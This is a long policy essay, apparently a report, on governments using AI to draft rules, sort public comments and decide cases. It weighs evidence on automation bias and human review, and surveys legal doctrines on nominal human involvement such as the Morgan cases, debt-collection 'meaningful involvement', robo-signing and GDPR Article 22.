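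ProPublica, citing department records and interviews with six staff members, reported in January 2026 that the department also planned to have Google's Gemini write regulations. According to meeting notes, general counsel Gregory Zerzan said a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes and said, "We want good enough." One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department did not respond to ProPublica, and Bradbury's remarks don't confirm that Gemini drafts rules.

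One person who attended a staff demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. An employee feared that the job would become proofreading. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had proposed something similar for repealing rules. Notice & Comment describes slides in which DOGE allotted lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace, a person could check 78 short comments in that time.

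The CDC has a second tool, described in HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, that uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule (Lee 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). Knowing commenters' positions does little to meet the legal duty. EPA tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters.

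### One comment in 40,000

Suppose a rail safety agency proposes to require a new brake valve on freight trains and receives 40,000 comments. Software correctly counts 30,000 that support the rule, 7,000 that object to the cost, 2,500 that ask for more time and 500 that question the valve's reliability.

One of the 500 is a retired engineer who attaches test results showing that the valve's seal shrinks in extreme cold, so the brakes may fail. The other 499 mostly complain that new equipment breaks down. The summary reads "Some commenters raised concerns about reliability", and the agency replies that it expects manufacturers to maintain high standards. This reply addresses the general concern but not the engineer's test results. If he had written that he supported the rule's aim, a tool that detects positions might have counted him among the 30,000 supporters.

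An accuracy score would not reveal the problem. Misjudging one comment in 40,000 lowers accuracy by 0.0025 percentage points, whether that comment is a form letter or the engineer's report. But if the agency issues the rule without addressing his evidence, a court could send the rule back.

Suppose also that 34,000 of the comments are copies of form letters, and that 900 of the remaining 6,000 have attachments. The agency could look for what the summary missed in several ways:

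| What a person reads | Number of comments | Would it turn up the engineer's evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all comments | 400 | A 1 percent chance |
| A random sample of the distinct comments | 400 | About a 7 percent chance |
| Comments the software found hard to classify | Perhaps 300 | Only if the software noticed that his point was unusual |
| Results of a search for evidence that the valve may not work | Perhaps 50 | Probably, if the software also searched the attachments |
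| Every comment with an attachment | 900 | Yes, if the reader opens the attachment and understands it |
| Every distinct comment | 6,000 | Yes, on the same condition |

A random sample of 400 comments can estimate public support to within about five percentage points, but a targeted search is much better for finding a single comment. The agency could have the software check each comment for a factual reason why the rule would fail, then give an engineer the original text of every match. To test the search, the agency could add a few invented technical objections to a copy of the comments and see how many the software finds.

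Reading all 6,000 distinct comments would take one person about 38 hours at the Scottish median pace, though technical comments would take far longer. Removing copies is also risky, because if the engineer had pasted his results at the bottom of a form letter, the software might have discarded his comment as a near-duplicate.

### The comparison with contractors

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that senior officials never read 40,000 comments. In GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the law professor Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them and sort them into categories. In 1936, in the first of the *Morgan* cases, the US Supreme Court accepted that assistants may sift and analyze evidence for the official who decides. Human sorters also make mistakes, and a current AI model may be more likely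 to notice a report of brake failure than a contractor reading her two-hundredth comment of the day.

Agencies may also need software to handle AI-generated comments. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 such comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the proposal. A House bill, H.R. 67, would explicitly add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments.

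This is a good defense of using software to sort comments, but it is weaker if no person reads the important ones afterward. A contractor whose instructions mention only themes can still call the agency when she finds the engineer's test results. Consult's record with "Other" suggests that software needs explicit instructions to look for the unexpected. The agency also needs someone who can recognize a serious objection. ProPublica found that the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

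Officials could also misuse the instructions. In a panel discussion covered by GovExec, Jonathan Walter, a lawyer at a civil rights organization, warned that officials could have AI ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. They could ask contractors to do the same, but a contractor might refuse or later testify about it.

Courts have set some limits on how far officials can rely on other people's reading. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the English Court of Appeal held that a minister does not automatically know what his officials know. It would be odd to treat him as knowing what only a program has processed. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian minister was required by law to consider people's representations himself. He left some confidential material, marked for women only, to a female adviser, and the court ruled that he had not considered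 it. Most consultation duties leave more room for delegation, but the official who decides still has to learn about the engineer's evidence from somebody.

### What a challenger would have to prove

The closest ruling on AI, from May 2026, concerned canceled grants. DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the Miami Herald, the judge wrote that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT". The law firm Sidley says the court also faulted the staff for using the model without defining DEI for it or understanding how it interpreted the term.

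A court could ask similar questions about an agency that told software to find "significant" comments without explaining what makes a comment significant. But the ruling did not address the duty to consider comments, so it offers only limited guidance.

People who want to challenge an agency's use of AI must first find out about it. EPA's statement refers to "certain rulemakings" without naming them. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reports that environmental groups asked for a "detailed disclosure" of any AI use in the repeal of the endangerment finding, the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, argues that agencies probably must give a reasoned response to comments that make legal arguments for such disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) summarizes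 proposals by the scholar Lucas Thevenard, who would have agencies publish their prompts and methods and regularly audit their AI tools.

The engineer could win without any of this information, by showing the court only his comment and the agency's failure to answer it. His case would be harder if AI had written a plausible answer and an official had approved it without reading it, because courts generally presume that officials did their duty.

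## Does human review improve AI decisions, and what else is it for?

Human review makes AI decisions more accurate when the reviewer is better than the AI at the task, or knows something about the case that the AI doesn't. When the AI is more accurate, the reviewer can easily add more mistakes than she removes. But legislatures also require human involvement for reasons other than accuracy, and these call for different kinds of rules.

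### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose software checks applications for rent assistance and a caseworker reviews the results. The software reports that one applicant has a second job, and she refuses him although the payslips in his file show only one. She has made an error of commission by following bad advice. On the next application, the software misses a dependent child, and so does she. This is an error of omission, which is harder to avoid because nothing on her screen prompts her to check.

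According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges readily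 disagreed with an algorithm, but often to detain defendants it had recommended for release.

Green reviewed other people's experiments and did not test the 41 policies in operation, so some of the policies may work better than those experiments suggest. In one study that Green cites, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

### What the experiments found

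In one of the larger tests, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

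About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favor women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. But even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although the professionals still passed on some of the AI's prejudice.

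EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The stakes were only a few euros, so professionals might take more care with a real applicant. But they might also be less independent at work, since participants in follow-up interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports the difference between two groups as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

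On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

In one of the studies, people classified photographs of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

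This is a problem for laws on human review, because an agency often buys software that outperforms its staff and then asks the same staff to check it. Crootof and colleagues call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that software lacks flexibility, add a person to provide it, and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get a slow system in which the person defers to the software on hard cases.

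These experiments tested older systems, and their participants included doctors, students and online workers. Current models outperform people at more tasks, so if the pattern holds, review will improve accuracy on fewer tasks. The Scottish trial of Consult used a language model, but its reviewers saw the labels first, so it can't show how many mistakes they missed.

### When a reviewer adds errors

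Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer then checks every file. She corrects 40 percent of the errors, or 20, but wrongly reverses 2 percent of the 950 correct decisions, or 19. The agency ends up with 49 errors instead of 50, after paying for about 167 hours of review at ten minutes per file.

If a better system gets only 1 percent wrong, the same reviewer fixes 4 of its 10 errors but introduces about 20 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to about 26. She is as good as before, but she has fewer errors to fix and can change more correct results by mistake.

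Let *c* be the share of errors she catches and *r* the share of correct results she wrongly reverses. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is higher than *r* / (*r* + *c*). Her threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8 percent. To avoid adding errors to the better system's results, she could wrongly reverse no more than about one correct result in 250. A reviewer who approves everything, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did at 1.2 seconds per claim, leaves the number of errors unchanged.

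The agency can change the result by giving reviewers more time, training them or choosing which files they see. The figures below are invented. The last two rows assume that the 100 most doubtful files contain 60 percent of the errors.

| What the reviewer does | Errors caught in the files she sees | Correct results wrongly reversed | Hours | Errors left if the AI gets 5% wrong | Errors left if the AI gets 1% wrong |
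|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Spends 10 minutes on every file | 40% | 2% | 167 | 49 | 26 |
| Spends 20 minutes on every file | 60% | 2% | 333 | 39 | 24 |
| Spends 10 minutes on every file, after training in when not to overrule | 40% | 1% | 167 | 40 | 16 |
| Spends 10 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful files | 40% | 2% | 17 | 39 | 9 |
| Spends 100 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful files | 80% | 2% | 167 | 27 | 7 |

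With the better AI, extra time on every file hardly helps, because the reviewer still wrongly reverses 2 percent of the correct results. Training against needless reversals helps more, but the total falls below 10 only when the reviewer checks just the files the AI marks as doubtful. HIIG, a German research institute, studied lending decisions and similarly found human judgment indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But the AI may be confident and wrong, and then its list of doubtful files won't include its worst mistakes, so the agency would also need people to check a random sample of the rest.

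Research suggests some ways to help reviewers catch more errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models rely too much on other software, also summarizes studies of people's over-reliance on AI. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Explanations can make it worse, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. A caseworker can quickly check "the payslip on page 4 shows a second employer", but not "high risk, mainly because of employment history". Green reports that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

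Incentives also affect human review. Under Nevada's plan for AI-drafted unemployment rulings, a referee signs the draft if she agrees with it. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the state then investigates the discrepancy, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The investigation could help the state improve the software, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice for a busy referee.

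Even ordinary reviewers help when software is bad enough. Crootof and colleagues report that in Michigan's MiDAS system, 44 percent of the fraud findings that a person reviewed were wrong, compared with 93 percent of those that nobody reviewed. The lower rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud, and review may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed.

The calculation also treats all errors as equal. Suppose the 1,000 files are all refusals of nursing care. At a 1 percent error rate, the reviewer restores care to 4 patients who need it and approves it for about 20 who don't. That increases the number of errors, but a legislature could reasonably accept five unnecessary approvals for each patient who regains needed care. State laws that require a clinician only for denials are consistent with this reasoning.

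Finally, measuring how well reviewers catch errors requires knowing which results are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under the European law also covers fundamental rights, where the right answer may be in dispute. If an employer and the company that built its hiring software disagree about what is fair, nobody can calculate what share of unfair results the reviewer caught.

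### Someone answerable

A person who signs a decision can lose her job or license over it, so she has a reason to refuse to sign if it looks wrong. The public can also question her, whereas the people who built a program may work for a company the applicant has never heard of.

But the person who signs often has little control over the system. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green objects that human oversight lets officials and vendors take credit when an algorithm works and blame its operator when it fails.

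The law could hold the organization responsible without requiring a human reviewer. An insurer can compensate a patient whether or not a doctor signed the denial, and a large payment may change the insurer's behavior more than dismissing one employee would. But compensation comes after the harm, and only if the patient complains, while a doctor can prevent the harm by refusing to sign. The case for requiring her signature therefore depends on whether she can refuse without being punished.

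### Discretion in unusual cases

Rules and software both work from categories, and some people don't fit them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk and assumes the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and won't accept one can correct the estimate.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but argues that it can mislead. A legislature should compare all the mistakes made with and without human review, including those reviewers make when they change correct results.

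Huq's main example is criminal sentencing. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq cites other research that found probation officers made a risk assessment's predictions less accurate when they overrode it.

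This is strong evidence against letting officials override any result they dislike, but weaker evidence against letting them reconsider a case when the applicant offers a relevant fact that the software didn't have. Taylor knew a fact that the background check had got wrong, so a reviewer would have had an advantage over the program by listening to her, but not by only rereading its output.

### Being heard by a person

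Many people want to explain themselves to another human, even if the explanation won't change the result. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that those who would replace flawed human judgment with machines overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with both empathy and preventing discrimination.

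Huq doubts that this justifies a right to a human decision. A rushed official may embarrass a claimant or dislike her on sight, and the official's reasoning may be as hard to understand as a program's. Some people may find it less humiliating to discuss debt or illness with a machine. Huq also suggests that the wish for a human listener may be a habit that the next generation won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI.

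Advances in AI have strengthened this objection since Huq wrote. The tools he discussed mostly made predictions from data, so a claimant could not reason with them. She can now give her account to a language model, answer questions about it and get a reply. She may still care that no person was present, but it is harder to argue that only a person can take in what she said.

Satisfying public preferences can also lead to worse outcomes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to having people choose where to look. They found far fewer. Residents had good reason to distrust officials after the city's water crisis, but the switch probably left some of them with dangerous pipes for longer.

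The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but the source of the data mattered much more to them. An agency that wants people to accept its decisions might gain more from explaining what information it used than from adding a reviewer the claimant never meets.

### Institutions that still depend on people

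*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Another reason is that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI takes over that work, a government loses one of its reasons to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence over society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

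Their subject is much larger than benefits interviews or customer service, but the same thing can happen inside an agency. A welfare department that needs 2,000 caseworkers has to give them orders that most of them will follow. Caseworkers can object, leak a memo or testify in court, and they can process only so many cases a day. Robodebt could grow so fast only because the government had removed most of the work staff did. Relying on many caseworkers would have limited the damage even if none of them was more accurate than the software.

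*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that depended on human labor have committed terrible abuses, so dependence on people is an unreliable safeguard. An agency's staff may also use their power to protect themselves instead of the public. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't. A law that binds every company in a market reduces this competitive pressure, and a public benefits office has no competitors.

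The argument doesn't justify having reviewers who merely sign. If an agency could dismiss them all and carry on as before, it doesn't depend on them, and they have no more influence over it than its software does. They may still keep their jobs, which Crootof and colleagues list as a separate "warm body" purpose.

### People who get no help now

Requiring human contact takes money and staff time, and it may leave some of the people it should protect without the service. Suppose 1,000 tenants a month contact an advice office that can pay for 200 hours of staff time. If the law requires an hour with a human adviser for each tenant, 200 tenants get advice and 800 get none. An AI system could answer all 1,000 and pass the 200 hardest cases to the staff. If it gave bad advice to 5 percent of the other 800, it would mislead 40 tenants and help 760 who would otherwise have had no advice.

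Those 800 were never going to see a good adviser, so comparing the AI with one is irrelevant in their case. This is probably the strongest argument against broad human-contact requirements. It also applies to patients who wait for a refill and families who lose food benefits because nobody answered the phone.

But bad advice can be worse than none. A tenant who stops paying rent on the software's wrong advice may lose a home she would otherwise have kept. The office's funders may also notice that the AI answers everyone and stop paying for the 200 hours. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a division in which the well-off keep human service while others get automated approximations, with examples from legal services and content moderation. A universal right to a human adviser can prevent this only if someone pays for enough advisers. Otherwise, most tenants will wait in a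 queue while richer ones hire a lawyer.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

A legislature that wants several of these things may need more than one rule, because the person who can provide one often can't provide the others.

| Purpose | Requirement that serves it | Requirement that does little for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Review of doubtful cases and a random sample, by people whose results the agency tests | A signature on every file |
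| Someone answerable | A named official who can change or stop the system | A junior employee who signs but can't refuse |
| Discretion in unusual cases | A person whom the applicant can reach, with power to depart from the usual result | A reviewer who sees only what the software saw |
| Being heard | An interview or hearing before the decision is final | A reviewer who never communicates with the applicant |
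| Institutions that depend on people | Enough trained staff doing work the agency can't do without | A fixed number of people approving finished decisions |

The requirements in the second column are expensive, so legislatures should reserve them for decisions in which the purpose matters. A tenant facing eviction has a much stronger claim to a hearing than someone renewing a parking permit. Accuracy is the weakest reason to require a person in every case, since a better program or a good audit may improve it more for the same money. Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require sound data and compliance with due process, privacy and equality.

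If a legislature has no purpose that justifies paying for a real reviewer, it should openly repeal the requirement. A nominal reviewer costs money and can take the blame for a system she doesn't control. Green adds that her presence gives the public a false sense of security. Her click can even deprive an applicant of the rights attached to "solely" automated decisions, as in the example of the Brazilian bank. Repeal is easiest to defend for simple calculations and for approvals that nobody wants to contest. A deeming provision could then let the computer decide, with a right to appeal to a person if something goes wrong.

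The best argument against repeal is that even a neglected requirement can be useful later. Patients could sue Cigna partly because California still had a law reserving denials to clinicians, regardless of how Cigna's doctors had been applying it. Brazil's Congress found it hard to restore the requirement for a human reviewer once the government had removed it from the law. Nominal review isn't enough to justify repeal, since the agency may have given reviewers too many files. The legislature should first ask whether it would still want human reviewers if they had the time and authority to do the job. If so, it should pay for that and enforce the rule.

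## How do courts tell real human involvement from a signature?

Courts look at what information the person had, what she did with it and whether she could have changed the result. Private companies often have to hand over that evidence in a lawsuit. American officials usually don't have to explain how they reached a decision, because courts presume that an official who signed it also considered it.

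### The Morgan cases

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the maximum rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture was invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary had not. Assistants could still sift the evidence for him. The order stated that he had given the entire record "careful consideration", but the Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because otherwise an official could satisfy the law "by mere assertion".

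The case went back for trial, and the Secretary testified. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had looked at parts of it from time to time, taken the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the case with officials who had argued the government's side. He accepted the 180 findings those officials had written, apart from some changes to the rates. He described the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings".

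In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down the Secretary of Agriculture's rate order mainly because he had adopted one side's findings without letting the livestock agents see and answer them. He had only skimmed the record, but the Court did not base its decision on that. It assumed he understood the evidence well enough, since he had read the briefs and talked to people who had analyzed it. When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court added that he had not made the findings from his own consideration of the evidence.

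The Secretary then issued a new order, and the agents' lawyers questioned him again about how much of the record he had studied. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the court upheld the new order and wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Lawyers can't cross-examine a judge about how she reached a verdict, and the court wanted to give officials the same protection. In *Franklin Savings v. Ryan* (1991), a federal appeals court wrote that courts had consistently applied this rule since *Morgan*, except in extraordinary circumstances.

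The 1941 ruling makes the 1936 duty hard to enforce. An official who approves an AI-written decision without reading the file breaks the duty to consider the evidence. But someone trying to prove this usually can't question her about what she read.

Courts have kept to this rule even when the circumstances looked suspicious. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to let challengers question the new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed complicated vitamin regulations 13 days after taking office. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a member of the immigration appeals board had decided more than 50 cases in a day, or about one every ten minutes. Another appeals court would not infer from that pace alone that he had failed to review the cases.

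In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court recognized two exceptions, allowing officials to be questioned after a strong showing of bad faith or when they had made no findings that a court could review. AI makes the second exception less useful because it can supply polished findings for every case, including those nobody has read.

Challengers who cannot question an official can sometimes prove their case from documents and other witnesses. In 2018 the Supreme Court blocked challengers from questioning the Secretary of Commerce about his decision to add a citizenship question to the census. In 2019 it still concluded, partly from internal emails, that his stated reason was contrived.

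The 1941 rule is sensible because without it, the losing side in almost any dispute could claim that the official hadn't read enough, and cabinet members would spend much of their time testifying. But the 1938 court was willing to assume that the Secretary understood the evidence partly because his staff had studied it. That assumption is harder to defend if software analyzed the evidence, wrote the findings and gave them to the only person involved. A court could still keep the official's reasoning private while letting a challenger see records of what she did, such as when she opened the file and how many other decisions she approved that hour.

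### A lawyer's name on a debt-collection letter

Private companies don't have this protection. The best-developed American law on nominal involvement concerns lawyers who lend their names to debt collectors. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from an attorney.

In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency pursued Christ Clomon for $9.42. According to LexPlug's *Christ Clomon v. Philip D. Jackson*, the agency sent about a million computer-generated letters a year. Five of the six that Clomon received had the printed signature of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel. Jackson had approved the form letters and the mailing procedures, but he had never looked at Clomon's file. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that this advance approval was not enough and that the letters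 were misleading because they implied that a lawyer had formed an opinion about Clomon's debt.

David Dickerson did more than Jackson. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the Seventh Circuit said that a company managing GM credit cards sent him about 2,000 overdue accounts a month. He or his staff checked each list for missing data, duplicates, bankruptcies and debtors in three states where he didn't send letters. He reviewed nearly all the lists himself and spent two or three hours a day on the company's work. The court still found his participation "purely nominal".

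The test was whether the lawyer had made a "considered, professional judgment" that the person was behind on the debt and that legal action might be appropriate. Dickerson could not have made that judgment. He received only each customer's name, address, account number, balance and overdue amount, and had no access to the company's files. His checks were yes-or-no questions that required no legal skill and took about three seconds per account. He couldn't negotiate or settle a debt, and the company had never asked him to sue anyone. It paid him $2.45 per account regardless of the result, which suggested to the court that it was paying for his name.

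Dickerson's two or three hours of work a day did not help him, because none of that work required judging whether a customer owed the money. The same reasoning would count against a reviewer who spends ten minutes correcting the grammar of an AI-written denial, but would help one who quickly opened the one document that decided the case. The company that hired Dickerson was also liable, because it had used his name to make its own letters look like a lawyer's.

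The debt-collection law differs from a human-contact requirement because it doesn't require anyone to hire a lawyer. The card company could have sent the letters in its own name, and the violation was the false impression that a lawyer was involved. Courts have therefore allowed a law firm to skip the review if its letter includes a disclaimer. Severson quotes a 2005 ruling that the disclaimer must make clear "even to the least sophisticated consumer" that no lawyer is acting in that role. If the law requires a doctor to review claims, a disclaimer wouldn't help an insurer, because telling a patient that no doctor reviewed her claim would confirm that the insurer broke the law.

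Lawyers for collectors object that courts invented the meaningful involvement doctrine. insideARM's *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA* points out that the law never mentions "meaningful involvement" or sets a level of care for lawyers. But the law does ban false implications, and a court can't decide whether an implication is false without asking what the lawyer did. The objection is stronger against judges who also prescribe how a careful lawyer should work.

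### How the doctrine became harder to use

Courts have extended the doctrine from letters to lawsuits. In *Rossi v. Kohn Law Firm, S.C.* (2020), a woman argued that the lawyer who signed a complaint against her had not assessed its merits. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin called such claims increasingly common. In *Diehm v. Messerli & Kramer, P.A.*, the same court considered a similar claim against a firm and referred to evidence of "mill-like" court filings.

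Other rulings have limited this higher standard, which covers only lawyers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Flat Rating Claims in FDCPA Class Action* (2018). An ordinary collection agency can participate in other ways, such as by returning consumers' calls. Lawyers can also rely on their role in designing a process. In 2018 a federal judge in Ohio ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and found that lawyers at the firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis were meaningfully involved. They had helped design and oversee the firm's collection process, although they did not review each account before a letter went out. The firm's argument is close to the one the court rejected in *Clomon*, and a company would make the same argument as the firm if its doctors had approved an AI system's rules but not its individual decisions.

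A written procedure can help a lawyer as well. In a case that Severson describes, Matthew Salyer swore that he had followed his firm's "Attorney Meaningful Involvement Procedure", which required a professional review of each file. The court accepted that his review was meaningful. His sworn statement is better evidence than the general statement in the Secretary's 1933 order, because he swore to specific steps and the other side could look for proof that he had skipped them. But if nobody finds such proof, the firm's description of its own procedure may decide the case.

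The biggest obstacle to these claims is now standing, the rule that a person can sue in federal court only if she has suffered a concrete injury. In *Buchholz v. Meyer Njus Tanick* (2020), according to the law firm Maurice Wutscher, a man who received two letters on another firm's letterhead alleged that no lawyer had reviewed his debts. The appeals court dismissed the case because the letters had not injured him. insideARM predicted that the ruling would give "powerful support" to lawyers fighting such claims. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court confirmed that breaking a federal law does not by itself give someone the right to sue.

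The outcome now depends on what the person did after receiving the letter. In one case from the National Consumer Law Center's summary of 2025 rulings (NCLC, 2026), a homeowner could sue over an allegedly false foreclosure threat because she had borrowed money and paid overdraft fees to meet the deadline. In another case, a jury awarded a woman $250, but an appeals court ruled that she had shown no injury. The same test applies to claims about lawyers' involvement, although neither case included one.

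State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, but some have a similar one. On May 12, 2026, a court in Cook County, Illinois, dismissed a debt-collection case for lack of a concrete injury, according to Orrick's *Illinois court extends state supreme court FCRA standing ruling to dismiss no-injury* (2026). If Ann Nielsen sued Dickerson today, a court might dismiss her case before anyone could ask him how long he had spent on her account. She assumed she might be sued, but she never answered his letter or paid because of it.

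### Robo-signing

In about half of US states, a lender normally has to go to court to foreclose on a home. Instead of sending a witness, it can file an affidavit in which an employee swears to know how much the borrower owes. During the housing crisis, mortgage companies had employees sign thousands of these statements.

Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, became the best-known example. Under questioning in 2009 and 2010, he said he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else for eight hours a day. He also admitted that he didn't read everything he signed and didn't sign in front of a notary, although the documents stated otherwise.

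Nicole Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, helped expose this. Her volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned Stephan in June 2010 because Stephan had signed the affidavit in her case. In September the judge withdrew an earlier ruling against her and ordered the lender's side to pay some of her legal costs. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that month, and other large companies soon suspended foreclosures.

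In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a settlement of about $25 billion with five mortgage companies over this and other abuses. Its new standards required employees to review reliable evidence of the debt before signing affidavits, and barred the companies from paying employees in ways that encouraged them to rush.

The companies argued that most of the borrowers were behind on their payments, so few had lost homes they should have kept. Even if that was right, a judge relied on the affidavit instead of hearing a witness. If the employee knew nothing about the loan, the judge had no evidence from a person. An AI system might have produced more accurate figures, but Stephan would still have signed a false statement that he knew they were correct.

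### Article 22 and symbolic review

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, even if nobody falsely signed it. A company may make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

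A company that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to add an employee to the process. In their guidance, regulators say the employee must have real influence on the result for the involvement to count, and should consider all the relevant data. They also tell companies to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but the Amsterdam appeal court took a similarly demanding approach in April 2023.

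That case concerned Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said a team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated first. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human role was little more than symbolic for at least several of the drivers. Uber had not shown that its employees had the necessary knowledge and qualifications or that they had spoken to the drivers, who had received mostly standard messages.

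The court expected Uber to prove its employees' involvement. Under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, an American court would start by assuming that an official had done her job, and the person she ruled against would have to disprove that with very little evidence available. A driver with that burden could never have found out what happened inside an office in Kraków.

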